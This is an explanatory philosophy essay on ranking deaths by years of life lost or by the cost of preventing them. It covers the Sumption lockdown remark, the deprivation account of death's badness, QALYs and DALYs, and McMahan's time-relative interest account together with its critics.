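# Ranking deaths by years lost or by the cost of preventing them: the unwelcome conclusions and the replies

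## What does it mean to rank deaths, and by what measures?

To rank deaths is to hold that some are worse than others, or that preventing some should take priority. Hospitals, regulators and charities rank deaths whenever they cannot prevent them all, and moral philosophers argue about the grounds for doing so. Two grounds are common. One is how much good life the person loses by dying, and the other is what it costs to prevent the death, measured by the other deaths that the same money could have prevented. Both seem like common sense, but applying either consistently leads to conclusions that many people find hard to accept.

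Jonathan Sumption, a 72-year-old former justice of the UK Supreme Court who campaigned against lockdown, made the argument from years lost on the BBC programme *The Big Questions* on 17 January 2021. The programme was debating whether the coronavirus lockdown was "punishing too many for the greater good". Sumption did not accept that all lives are of equal value. He said his children's and grandchildren's lives were worth more than his own because they had more of life ahead of them. Deborah James, a 39-year-old podcast host with stage 4 bowel cancer, replied that he was calling her life not valuable. The Independent's *Lord Sumption tells stage 4 cancer patient her life is ‘less valuable’* reports that he interrupted to correct her, saying, "I said it was less valuable." James asked who he was to put a value on life.

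The reasoning behind the remark is that people who die lose the life they had left, and the young have more left than the old, so a policy that harms the young to protect the old loses more life than it saves. An essay on the website of the polling firm YouGov quotes Sumption as saying on air that the older you are, the less valuable your life is "because there's less of it left". He stated the principle in terms of age, but his reason applies to anyone with a short time to live, including James, who was 33 years younger than he was.

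Sumption later said that he had misunderstood what James was responding to, and apologised if she had misinterpreted him. In a hostile newspaper column, *The inhumanity of deeming some lives 'more valuable' than others*, Birrell (2021) reports that Sumption also said he had been using a "standard concept in health economics". The barrister Adam Wagner, quoted in *Lawyers left stunned* (Hussain, 2021), granted that scarce resources such as donor organs force people to debate who gets priority, but objected to calling some lives "more valuable" to protect in an argument about lockdown. Wagner had a point about the word, because "less valuable" can mean that a person matters less, that she has less to lose by dying, or that she has a weaker claim on scarce help. Sumption needed only the second claim for his argument.

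### Ranking by loss and ranking by cost

Ranking deaths by loss means ordering them by how much good life each victim loses. The broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer defended Sumption by arguing that someone who can save either an eight-year-old or an eighty-year-old from a fire, but not both, knows which to save. The two rescues cost the same, so the choice depends only on the size of the loss.

Outside such cases, rescues differ in cost, sometimes enormously. The ranking by cost orders deaths by the opportunity cost of preventing them, which is the best thing that could have been done with the same money, time or supplies. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) treats the issue as unavoidable in regulation, because resources used to reduce one risk are no longer available for other purposes. As the YouGov essay points out, somebody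 who believed that no cost is too great to prevent a death would have to ban road traffic.

A death ranks high by cost when preventing it takes few resources away from other uses. This ranking orders claims on resources and does not measure how bad a death is. If a sachet of salts would have kept a child from dying of dehydration, the sachet's low price does not make the child's loss any smaller, but it does make the case for buying the sachet overwhelming.

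The two rankings differ in this invented example. A small fund can prevent deaths elsewhere for $10,000 each. Three strangers who will die without treatment apply to it. With treatment, each will live in full health for the number of years in the table.

| | Age | Years lost by dying now | Cost of rescue | Deaths the money could prevent elsewhere | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
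| Ana | 10 | 70 | $700,000 | 70 | $10,000 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | $8,000 | 0.8 | $200 |
| Cora | 75 | 10 | $5,000 | 0.5 | $500 |

The order by years lost is Ana, Ben, Cora. By cost it is Cora, Ben, Ana, and by cost per year gained it is Ben, Cora, Ana. If a new drug cut the price of Ana's treatment to $1,000, she would move from last to first in the ranking by cost, though the years she stands to lose would be the same.

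The two rankings are not fully independent, however, because ranking by cost requires deciding how to count the rescues that a treatment displaces. Ana's treatment at its original price displaces seventy. If each of those seventy people is 89 with one year left, they would lose seventy years of life in total, the same as Ana alone. A fund manager who counts deaths will turn Ana away, while one who counts years will be indifferent between saving her and saving the seventy.

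### Why death is a loss at all

Ranking deaths by loss assumes that death harms the person who dies, which the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) denied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Death* (2002, revised 2026) reconstructs his argument as follows. Only experiences are good or bad for us in themselves, and anything else is good or bad for us only if it causes such experiences. A dead person has no experiences, so being dead is neither good nor bad for her, and there is no harm to rank. The argument allows that painful dying is bad, since pain is an experience, but it implies that a death during sleep is neither good nor bad for the sleeper.

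The standard reply is the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for the person who dies because of the good life it takes away. Its best-known modern statement is Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel agreed with Epicurus that being dead has no unpleasant features of its own, but he rejected the idea that a misfortune must be something its victim feels. A man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. An intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant has suffered a catastrophe, even though he does not mind. We pity him because of the gap between his life as it is and his life as it could have been, and death creates the same kind of gap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who lies unconscious through a joyful occasion is worse off for missing it, whether or not she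 suffers as a result.

Epicurus's follower Lucretius asked why anyone should regret the ages after their death when nobody regrets the ages before their birth. Nagel answered that a man would have had the time after his death if he had not died then. The time before his birth is different, because anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else.

Philosophers still disagree about when the harm of death takes place, since the victim has lost nothing before death and no longer exists afterwards. They have defended every possible answer, including that the harm has no date. The dispute matters less for ranking deaths than it might seem to, because the comparison comes out the same whatever the answer. The deprivation account compares two whole lives, the one that ended and the longer one that would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda,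 who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 flourishing years followed by five bad ones. Her death is bad for her to the extent that those thirty years would have been good on balance. If most of them would have been miserable, the same death would have been good for her. In the simplest form of the deprivation account, the life comparative account, a death is bad by exactly the amount that the longer life would have been better than the shorter one.

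Nagel himself ranked the deaths of two writers, judging that Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. But he added that Tolstoy's loss may still have been terrible, since a loss can rank below another and still be large. Nobody pities a man of 82 for failing to reach 300, but Nagel was less sure how likely a longer life has to be before missing it counts as a misfortune.

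### Counting what is lost

Applying the ranking by loss to a population requires a unit. James Vaupel, a policy researcher at Duke University, argued that deaths are the wrong one. He wrote in *Early Death* (1976), "But lives are never saved; they are prolonged." A swimmer whom a lifeguard pulls from the sea will die later of something else, so the lifeguard has given him the time in between. The natural unit for that time is the life-year, one year of life gained by a person whose death is postponed.

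Early deaths make up a much larger share of the total when we count years lost instead of deaths. Of the nearly two million people who died in the United States in 1974, 36 per cent were under 65. Vaupel estimated that these early deaths accounted for 83 per cent of the life lost, after an adjustment for quality. Without that adjustment, the share was 68 per cent if he counted years lost before age 90, and 97 per cent if he stopped counting at 70. Nagel's puzzle about how likely the longer life must be arises here as the choice of an age at which to stop counting. A woman who dies at 75 loses fifteen years if the count runs to 90, and none if it ends at 70.

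Counting years alone is too crude for most purposes. Nagel observed that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that ends in death twenty years later, which suggests that the twenty unconscious years are worth nothing to the patient. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, accounts for this by weighting each year of life by health, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Zeckhauser and Shepard (1976), in *Where Now for Saving Lives?*, named the unit and proposed a way to find the weights. A patient considers an operation that will either restore her to full health or kill her at once, and the weight is the chance of success at which she cannot decide whether to have it. If that chance is 80 per cent, a year in her present condition counts as 0.8.

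One of their own examples shows how the unit can change a decision. A patient has at most two years to live and a 40 per cent chance of dying at the end of the first, whatever anyone does. Untreated, he will have a health weight of 0.9 this year and 0.7 next year. An operation would bring him to full health but has a 20 per cent chance of killing him. Working through the probabilities gives these expected totals:

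| | Life-years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| No operation | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| Operation now | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Operation next year, if still alive | 1.48 | 1.38 |

A doctor who counts life-years leaves him alone. One who counts QALYs operates next year.

Analysts today usually take the weights from surveys of the public. *Annexe 3* (2020), part of a British government review of how to value a year of life, describes the most common system, a questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public have valued the possible combinations of answers, and they rate some below zero, meaning worse than being dead. One QALY can be a year in full health or two years in a state that people rate at 0.5.

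The QALY is also used to rank deaths by the cost of preventing them. According to Mason and Towse (2008), in *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams*, the British health economist Alan Williams wanted a single measure of outcome so that planners could see the opportunity cost of a treatment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the National Health Service in England should fund, compares treatments by their cost per QALY. Paton (2021), in *Jonathan Sumption has completely misunderstood what makes a life valuable*, argued against Sumption on this basis that QALYs assess medical interventions and were never meant to assess lives. Paton is right about what NICE does, but the distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of QALYs a treatment yields depends partly on how long and how well its patients can expect to live. Critics'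 objections to the measure start from this dependence.

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one healthy year lost to early death or ill health, so a good health programme averts DALYs and gains QALYs. The DALY's weights are the reverse of the QALY's, running from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A man who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2, and then dies thirty years early, accounts for 2 + 30 = 32 DALYs.

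Safety regulators mostly work with money instead. The value of a statistical life is what a population would pay for small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one fewer death. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, each of 100,000 people would pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The agency warns against reading this as what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Regulators use the value as a ceiling on what they will spend per death prevented. For analyses with 2025 as the base year, the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million.

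American agencies assign the same value to preventing a death at any age, whether eight or eighty. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance under which its analysts would test the effect of valuing under-18s at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited thin evidence and the problem that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. A health economist who uses QALYs would find the uniform figure just as odd, because it gives the same weight to losing seventy years of life as to losing one.

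### Four questions about a death

Much of the anger over Sumption's remark came from running together questions that have separate answers:

1. How bad is the death for the person who dies?
2. How bad is it overall, counting everyone it affects?
3. How wrong would it be to cause it?
4. How strong is the reason to prevent it?

The deprivation account measures only how bad a death is for the victim. If a hermit and a father of three both die at forty, each with forty good years ahead of him, they lose the same amount, but the father's death is worse overall because his children lose him too. The account also doesn't measure how wrong a killing is. Cora, in the example above, has a seventh as many years to lose as Ana, but hardly anyone would infer that murdering Cora is a seventh as wrong. A common explanation is that murder violates a right that everyone holds equally, however long they have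 left.

The reason to prevent a death can depend on things unrelated to how bad the death is. A lifeguard on duty has a reason to rescue a drowning swimmer that a sunbather lacks, though the death would be equally bad either way. Cost can also matter in this way, since the original price of Ana's treatment weakened the fund's reason to treat her without making her death any less bad for her.

Sumption started with how much life his grandchildren have ahead of them and concluded that the government should stop confining the young to protect the old. This moves from what a victim stands to lose to which deaths to prevent and what to give up to prevent them, and it takes further premises. He had to assume that interrupted schooling and stalled careers can be measured on the same scale as deaths. He also needed aggregation, the adding up of different people's gains and losses to decide what to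 do. Someone can accept everything he said about his grandchildren and reject either premise.

James's answer, that life is sacred, best fits the question of how wrong it is to kill. The YouGov essay describes the fear behind answers like hers, that accepting some lives are worth less than others opens the way to eugenics and to killing the old when they become a burden. That follows only if the wrongness of killing depends on how much the victim loses, and some philosophers think it partly does.

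## Is a newborn's death worse than a young adult's?

According to the life comparative account it is, and by a wide margin. The account applies to death a general rule about how good or bad any event is for someone. The philosopher Ben Bradley, who defends the account, states the rule as a subtraction:

> value of an event for a person = value of her actual life − value of the life she would have had without the event

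Suppose that a full life lasts 80 years and that each year is worth 1. The formula gives 75 − 80 = −5 for a woman who dies at 75, 20 − 80 = −60 for a woman who dies at 20, and 0 − 80 = −80 for a baby who dies on the day she is born. Every good day that someone has lived makes the loss smaller, so the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist.

If deaths are ranked by years lost and we begin to exist at conception, nobody loses more by dying than a newly fertilised egg. The moral philosopher McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, dates our beginning to when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably towards the end of the period between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. On that view, the worst death is that of a 28-week fetus. He finds it hard to believe that such a fetus suffers a greater misfortune than a dying teenager, and harder still that, effects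 on other people aside, there is a stronger reason to save the fetus. Burden-of-disease studies have relied on this ranking, and he calls it "a terrible mistake" that they imply that saving some number of very premature infants takes priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

### The argument from embryo loss

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argued against the life comparative account from how people respond to miscarriage (quoted in Millum 2015, *Age and Death*). Most people believe that each of us began to exist at conception. On what McMahan called a conservative estimate, two of every three human conceptions end in natural death before birth. Anyone who thought those deaths as serious as the death of an older child or adult would have to see them as a continuing tragedy on an enormous scale and want society to mobilise against it. But society spends far less on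 preventing miscarriage than on diseases, such as AIDS, that kill far fewer. McMahan's explanation is that people do not regard an embryo's death as a serious misfortune for the embryo, even if they believe that the embryo was one of us.

Millum adds that the United States had 1,118,000 miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with 2,471,984 deaths after birth. The National Institutes of Health had an annual budget of almost $31 billion. About $1.3 billion of this went to its institute for child health, which spent a small fraction of that on preventing miscarriage.

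Ord (2008), in *The scourge*, used the same facts to challenge a different claim, that embryos have the same moral status as adult humans from conception. He argued that anyone who holds this view must regard natural embryo loss as one of the greatest problems of our time and do almost everything possible to prevent it. His paper opens with a thought experiment, which Secular Pro-Life's *Pro-Choice Thought Experiment* quotes to criticise it. A new disease, the Scourge, adds more than 200 million deaths a year to the existing 55 million and cuts life expectancy from 78 to 29. Ord then reveals that the Scourge is natural embryo loss, which by his figures kills thirty times as many as cancer, and more than three times as many every year as the Second World War killed in six years.

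The life comparative account concerns how much an individual loses by dying, which is separate from the individual's moral status, or how much they count. Someone could therefore escape Ord's argument by holding that an embryo has little moral status, and still have to accept that it loses more by dying than anyone else.

Both arguments use high estimates of embryo loss. Jarvis (2017) examined the sources for the common claim that 70 per cent or more of embryos die before birth in *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*, and found them weak. One of the most cited, a hypothesis published in *The Lancet*, has no quantitative value. More cautious estimates range from 40 to 60 per cent, though losses before implantation are extremely hard to measure. If half of all embryos die, the world's 140 million or so births a year imply about 140 million natural deaths before birth. This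 is some 80 million fewer than Ord's figure but more than twice the 55 million deaths from all other causes, so using the lower estimate does little to weaken either argument.

A better objection is that indifference to a death does not show that the death matters little. The blogger Cold Button Issues, in *Toby Ord’s The Scourge, Reviewed*, parodies the inference with a friend who has just bought a $5,001 emerald brooch. The friend reasons that people in developing countries cannot have moral standing, because everybody would rather take a nice holiday than give the $5,000 it costs to save one of them. The parody shows that spending is poor evidence of what people believe. But most people who neglect distant children will admit, if pressed, that the children's deaths are terrible, and few will say the same of an embryo that failed to implant. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*,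 observes that even opponents of abortion tend not to react to an early miscarriage as they would to the death of a 12-year-old, and that reaction is better evidence for his conclusion than the size of any research budget.

### Bradley's objection and Millum's repair

*The Ethics of Killing* contains another argument against the life comparative account, which Bradley took to be the main one. In *The Worst Time to Die* (2008) he reconstructed it in four premises, which Millum sets out in full:

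- P1. If the life comparative account is true, death is extremely bad for its victim at the earliest stage of life.
- P2. Never coming into existence is not bad for anyone.
- P3. If P2 is true and very early death is extremely bad, then it is extremely important to stop someone from coming into existence who would die just afterwards.
- P4. It is not extremely important to do that.

The argument's conclusion is that the life comparative account is false. Bradley rejected P3 because it is true only if preventing great harms is always important. Suppose a doctor cures you of a deadly disease, and ten years later an unrelated illness kills you, depriving you of ten more years. Without the cure, you would not have suffered that later harm. But you have no complaint against the doctor, since you would not have had those last ten years either way. The same goes for a fetus that will die as soon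 as it exists. Preventing its existence would prevent the harm of its death, but would not give it the good life that death would take away.

Millum concedes all of this, and notes that McMahan made the same point later in his book. But Bradley's example offers only two options, preventing the fetus from existing or letting it exist and die. With miscarriage there is a third option, finding out how to keep the fetus alive. If the life comparative account were true, refusing to fund promising research would mean letting some future fetuses lose eighty good years each, so there would be powerful reasons to fund it, but hardly anyone thinks there are. The argument from embryo loss therefore still holds, because it does not depend on comparing early death with never existing.

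Millum's repair requires embryos that could have lived long lives. An embryo with a lethal genetic fault may have had no such prospect. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), discusses a similar case, in which a young woman he calls Genette dies of an incurable genetic condition, and anyone born without the condition would have been somebody else. One could say that Genette loses nothing because she had the longest life she could have had. One could also compare her with the person most like her who lacks the defect, or imagine, contrary to the laws of nature, that the defect never took effect. A defender of the life comparative account who gives the first answer can deny that the deaths of many embryos are great tragedies, but not the deaths of those that a treatment could have saved.

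Bradley also suggested in passing that an early death might be an immense harm that matters little morally, either because fetuses do not deserve benefits as adults do or because they have a lower moral status. Millum doubts that desert could make such a large difference. He replies to the appeal to status that people usually decide how strong the reason is to prevent a harm by considering how bad it is for the victim. On his account, they think a miscarried embryo has suffered little harm, rather than a great harm that they may ignore. Millum also points out that if moral status rises gradually through development, priorities for health spending would be much the same as if the harm itself rises gradually.

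### Weighting the lost years

McMahan's own explanation of why early deaths matter less starts from Derek Parfit's work on why people have a special concern for their own futures. Parfit concluded that this concern is rational because of the relations that normally come with being the same person, such as memories, intentions later carried out, and lasting beliefs and traits, rather than because of identity itself. He drew on a case in which a man's body is fatally injured and a surgeon transplants each half of his brain into the body of a different identical brother, whose own cerebral hemispheres are gone. If only one half had survived, the man would have lived on in that brother's body. When both transplants succeed, he cannot be both of the people who wake up, since they are two people, yet he has kept most of what he wanted from survival.

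A person either is or is not the same individual as some later person, but the psychological connections between them come in degrees. A newborn has no idea that it has a future, and hardly any of its mental life will last into adulthood. It would be the same individual as the woman of 40 it may become, but it has so little psychological connection to her that, in McMahan's words, its lost future "might just as well have belonged to someone else".

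This is the time-relative interest account. McMahan first proposed in 1988 that each good a death takes away should count for more, the closer the psychological connection would have been between the victim at death and the victim when the good arrived. In McMahan's later statement, the strength of an interest depends on the size of the benefit and the strength of the connection. He does not say how to combine the two, but multiplying them is the simplest way:

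> loss at death = the sum, over all the future years, of (good in that year × strength of connection to that year)

The life comparative account is the special case in which every connection has a strength of 1. At the other extreme, *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains that an early embryo is not harmed by its death, because it has no psychology and so no connection to anything later.

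All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Each victim would otherwise have lived to 85 in full health, and the weight is the average strength of connection over the years lost.

| Victim | Years lost | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, moderate discount | 85 | 0.25 | 21.25 |
| Newborn, steep discount | 85 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| 20-year-old | 65 | 0.80 | 52 |
| 75-year-old | 10 | 0.90 | 9 |

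On either discount, the 20-year-old loses far more than the newborn, as McMahan wanted. But on the steep discount the newborn also loses less than the 75-year-old, as it does at any weight below about 0.106. Many people who would save a student before a baby would be appalled to save a pensioner before a baby. McMahan's account neither requires nor rules out so low a weight. He thinks the misfortune of a 28-week fetus may be negligible, and a baby born at full term is only about three months older.

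Weighting by connection might seem to imply that personal change is bad, since a 20-year-old who will be very different at 50 is less connected to her 50-year-old self. McMahan replies that a change that fulfils a person's own plans itself connects her earlier and later selves. Other improvements can be worth having even if they weaken the connection.

The account is one form of gradualism, the view that death becomes worse for the victim through early development and then less bad with age. Millum describes other arguments for the same pattern that do not rely on Parfit's theory. Peter Singer holds that killing a person normally thwarts a wide range of preferences about the future, and children acquire such preferences gradually. Joel Feinberg distinguished welfare interests, such as health and freedom from pain, from the larger aims they serve, such as raising a family or writing a book.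 An infant has no such aims for death to defeat. McMahan also gives further reasons for discounting an infant's loss, including that its life does not yet have a story for death to interrupt.

The age at which the peak falls is less settled. Millum thinks a normal five-year-old already has the capacities the peak requires, since she understands past and future, forms close friendships and may fear death. He says that putting the peak much later would commit us to elitist views about how sophisticated a child's projects must be before her future matters. McMahan admits it is hard to say where the peak is, or whether it is a plateau, but allows that there is a case for placing it before adolescence.

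### When should we measure the connection?

A person's connection to her future changes in strength as she grows up, so the account has to specify when to measure it. The Oxford philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Lives* (2004). A doctor has two patients, a newborn baby and a young adult. Each has a disease that will kill in thirty years unless the doctor treats it now, and she can treat only one. The adult has the stronger interest in survival today. In thirty years the baby will be thirty and the adult well into middle age, and the younger patient will then have the stronger interest. The account therefore implies that the doctor should treat the adult now and, in thirty years, undo that decision if she can, which Broome called incoherent.

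Millum answers that a person's connection to her future should be measured at the time she would die, so the baby's weak connection today is irrelevant. The doctor should treat the baby, who would otherwise die at thirty, because that death would be the worse one. He compares two bombs planted in a kindergarten, one set to explode tomorrow and the other in six years. The second bomber is just as guilty of murder, although his victims do not exist yet. McMahan reports that he and Broome agreed in 2013 that the objection was based on a misinterpretation of his view.

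Millum's answer seems right, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose one newborn has a disease that will kill her tonight, another has a disease that will kill her at thirty, and each would live to 80 if treated now. With a weight of 0.25 for a newborn and 0.8 for a thirty-year-old, curing the first baby averts a loss of 80 × 0.25 = 20, and curing the second averts a loss of 50 × 0.8 = 40. Millum's answer therefore implies that the doctor should cure the second baby, even though she would have thirty good years without treatment.

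Broome (2019), in *The Badness of Dying Early*, gave up his original objection and raised a new one for each of two readings of the account. On the first reading, a person's interest in the same event can change over time. He imagines a woman who at 90 could have a painful treatment that would let her live to 95. At 95 she would be able to remember her life at 30, but not her life at 90. At 30, it seems to be in her interest that she have the treatment later, but at 90 it seems to be against her interest, so at 30 she has reason to stop her later self from refusing it. Broome objects that the right thing for her to do at 30 cannot be to block the right thing for her to do at 90.

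McMahan replies that the example is impossible as it stands, because any memory of age 30 that exists at 95 must have been in her brain at 90 too. But he accepts that better examples may exist, and denies that there is anything wrong with them. Parfit had described a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and to lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise never to revoke it. Many of Parfit's readers did not find this irrational, though it frustrates an interest the man will later have.

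On the second reading, the interest in avoiding a death has only one strength, which depends on the person's connections at the time of that death. Broome charges that this makes the account intransitive, meaning that it ranks one life above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. A life can be written as a list of how well it goes in successive periods. The life (1, −1, 4) contains more good than (1, 1, 1), so it is better. And (1, 1, 1) is better than (1), a life that ends after the first period. But if someone at the end of the first period is closely connected to herself in the second period and weakly connected to herself in the third, with invented weights of 1 and 0.2, the future (−1, 4) is worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 to her, and she is better off dying. The third life, (1), therefore ranks above the first, (1, −1, 4).

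McMahan rejects this reading and also thinks the charge mixes two kinds of judgment. The first two comparisons concern how good whole lives are, while the third concerns what is in someone's interest at a particular time, so it does not contradict them. This removes the circle but greatly limits the account. McMahan says it measures only the strength of the interests that a death frustrates, not how much worse the death makes the outcome. An official choosing between two hospital programmes needs to know which outcome is better, and the account cannot settle that without a further principle about how interests count.

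Broome wants the badness of death to follow from a theory of how good lives are. He has proposed another way to defend the intuition that infant deaths are less bad. According to a report on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he suggested that each of us comes into existence with a "debt" of well-being, which we repay as we develop into persons. Suppose, for illustration, that the debt is 40. A fetus with 80 good years ahead would gain a net 40 by living, while a 20-year-old who had repaid the debt would lose the full value of her remaining 60 years by dying. This produces the ranking gradualists want without discounting for weak connections. But the debt itself needs a justification, and its size determines how much an infant's death matters.

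Broome also points out that, looking back, his own death in infancy would have been a great loss to him. McMahan replies that an adult's interest in having survived infancy can never go unsatisfied, because anyone who has it must have survived. He adds that if this interest gave others a reason to save infants, an adult's interest in having been conceived would give them a reason not to use contraception.

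### Death against lifelong illness

Gradualism has a different problem when planners have to compare deaths with illnesses. In Millum's example, a full life lasts 80 years and a newborn's death counts for a quarter of the years lost, so the death comes to 80 × 0.25 = 20 DALYs. A lifelong disability with a weight of 0.5 comes to 80 × 0.5 = 40 DALYs. Saving a newborn but leaving her with the disability would then seem to do her more harm than good, although her life would be well worth living.

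A reason for discounting only the death is that an illness sets back a person's interests whenever she has it, including all her years as an adult with plans of her own. But Millum argues that when the decision determines whether the baby lives at all, we should judge every option from her standpoint at that moment and apply the same discount to each. A life with the disability then falls short of full health by 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10 DALYs, and death by 20, so we should save her.

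Choices between different babies are harder. In Millum's example, a hospital has a limited supply of a drug for an illness that kills some newborns and permanently blinds others. A blood test shows which babies face which outcome, and one dose cures either. Blindness has an assumed weight of 0.5. The babies who would go blind will live either way, so treating one averts 40 DALYs, with no discount. Treating one who would die averts 20 after the discount. By this count, the hospital does twice as much good by saving one baby's sight as by saving another's life, even though death is twice as bad as blindness for anyone choosing between them.

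Millum welcomes this result. He argues that if some deaths are worse than others, and people can reasonably trade length of life for health, then curing one person's illness will sometimes do more good than saving another person's life. That is true as a general principle, but this case is still hard to accept. The discount was supposed to capture ordinary intuitions about which deaths are worst, and most people would surely give the drug to the dying baby. Millum notes that the hospital might still have reason to do so, because the babies who would die are worse off than those who would go blind. But the hospital would then be overriding the discount out of concern for the worst off.

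### Interests that exist only if the individual survives

When a fetus dies, the strong interests that it would have had as an adult never come into existence. McMahan calls an interest dependent if it will exist only if someone does a certain act, or only if someone does not do it, and he admits that such interests cause trouble for his account. His chapter gives two cases, in both of which a fetus will die painlessly unless a doctor treats it at once:

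- In *Suffering Now*, the treatment causes a few weeks of moderate suffering. The individual then lives for some years in a neutral state, followed by many years of happiness.
- In *Suffering Later*, the treatment brings a few weeks of mild pleasure. Some neutral years follow, and then months of intense suffering before death.

On the time-relative interest account, the fetus has at most a negligible interest in its later happiness or suffering, because it has almost no connection to its distant future. Only the first few weeks should matter much, so the doctor should let the fetus die in *Suffering Now* and save it in *Suffering Later*. But McMahan suspects that most people would treat the fetus in the first case, and he believes that the doctor should not treat it in the second. Given these judgments, the later interests seem to matter. But if they always matter, the strong interests of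 the future adult give us a reason to save every fetus and a similar reason to have children, and the account can no longer explain why fetal deaths are minor misfortunes.

McMahan tentatively proposes treating suffering and happiness differently. Under his Asymmetric Interest Account, a future interest in avoiding suffering gives us a reason to prevent the suffering even if nobody yet has a stake in it, but a future interest in a benefit gives us a reason to provide it only if somebody has a stake in it now. McMahan argues that this doesn't imply that every fetus would be better prevented from living, even though all lives contain some suffering, because happiness can compensate for suffering in the same life without being a reason to start or continue that life. But the proposal still gives the wrong answer in *Suffering Now*. McMahan says he prefers a weaker version, in which future benefits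 do give us reasons, though not such strong ones.

Injuries before birth also led McMahan to change his mind. In his example, a pregnant woman refuses folic acid supplements and takes daily saunas, knowing that both choices raise the risk of spina bifida, and her daughter is born with a serious case. McMahan used to hold that such conduct was wrong because it would frustrate strong interests the child would have as an adult. He now thinks this explanation often fails, because the condition shapes the daughter's whole life, including whom she marries and what she comes to care about. Most of what she values would have been missing from the healthier life, so her actual interests may be better served by the life she has. He concludes that causing the injury is wrong for much the same reason as creating a worse-off person when one could have created a better-off one. The life comparative account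 gives a more direct explanation, that the injury is bad for the daughter because it makes her life worse.

### Should health policy favour young adults?

If a young adult's death is worse than a newborn's, it seems natural for health services to give young adults priority. Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, argues that they should not, because this priority conflicts with three other principles that are harder to give up. He states the priority as *Young Adults over Newborns*: other things equal, we ought to save one person from dying as a young adult rather than another from dying as a newborn, even if the newborn would gain twice as many healthy years. The other principles are:

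- *Saving Newborns from Death*: we ought to save a newborn rather than let it die, even if it will then die at 30.
- *Weak Life Extension*: we ought to give one newborn 80 healthy years rather than give a different newborn 70.
- *Acyclicity*: if we ought to choose *a* over *b*, and *b* over *c*, then it is not the case that we ought to choose *c* over *a*.

Alex and Ben are newborns with fatal diseases, and a clinic can receive only one of three medicines:

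| Medicine sent | Alex's age at death | Ben's age at death |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

We should send Y rather than X, because Y gives Alex thirty years and leaves Ben no worse off. *Young Adults over Newborns* implies that we should send Z rather than Y, because Z saves Alex from dying at 30 and gives him forty more years, even though Ben dies as a newborn and loses eighty. But we should send X rather than Z, because eighty years for Ben are better than seventy for Alex. So for each medicine, we should send one of the others instead. Someone with these preferences would pay a little to swap X for Y, then Y for Z, then Z for X, and end up with the original medicine and less money.

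A smaller discount has the same problem. Suppose that Alex would die at 5 with medicine Y and at 79 with medicine Z, and that a five-year-old's death carries no discount, as Millum's view of five-year-olds suggests. Alex then has 74 years at stake against Ben's 80. The same circle appears if the weight for a newborn is below 74/80, or 0.925. Almost any form of gradualism that health planners would notice in practice sets the weight below that.

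Campbell concludes that we should reject *Young Adults over Newborns*, though he does not claim that his case is decisive. McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, keeps it and rejects *Acyclicity* instead. He thinks saving someone who has only just begun to exist is morally like causing a new person to exist, which we have some reason to do, but less than we have to save an existing person with a strong interest in living. When the choice is between Y and Z, Alex will reach 30 whichever medicine we send, and will then have a strong interest in living. When X is one of the two options, he may never reach 30. The strength of our reason to help him therefore depends on which two options we compare, so McMahan thinks we should not expect the comparisons to yield a single ranking of the three options.

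When all three medicines are available, McMahan would send Y, which gives both children a good life, even though he would send Z if only Y and Z were available. He argues that Alex could not reasonably complain about dying at 30, because if we ruled out Y for his sake, the right choice between X and Z would be X, under which he would have died at once. This reply violates *Contraction Consistency*, another principle that Campbell relies on, which requires that the right choice from a set remain right when other options are removed.

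The argument is clearest for individuals who have only just begun to exist, and McMahan replaces Campbell's newborns with them for most of his reply. A real newborn has a slight connection to her future, so the comparison with never existing is less exact for the patients that health services treat. McMahan's answer also makes the clinic's choice depend, oddly, on a medicine that nobody would use. Medicine X is never better than Y for either child and is worse for Alex, so nobody would send it when Y was available. But adding X to the stock changes McMahan's choice from Z to Y, and Ben then lives to 80 instead of dying as a newborn.

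## Is it less wrong to kill someone who has little time left?

Suppose that killing is wrong mainly because it harms the victim by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had, and that a wrong is more serious the more harm it does. Then murdering an 85-year-old, or a patient with a month to live, is less wrong than murdering a 20-year-old. If both would have lived in good health to 90, the younger victim loses seventy years and the older one loses five. On the simplest version of the argument, wrongness is proportional to the loss, so fourteen murders of 85-year-olds would be as wrong as one murder of a 20-year-old.

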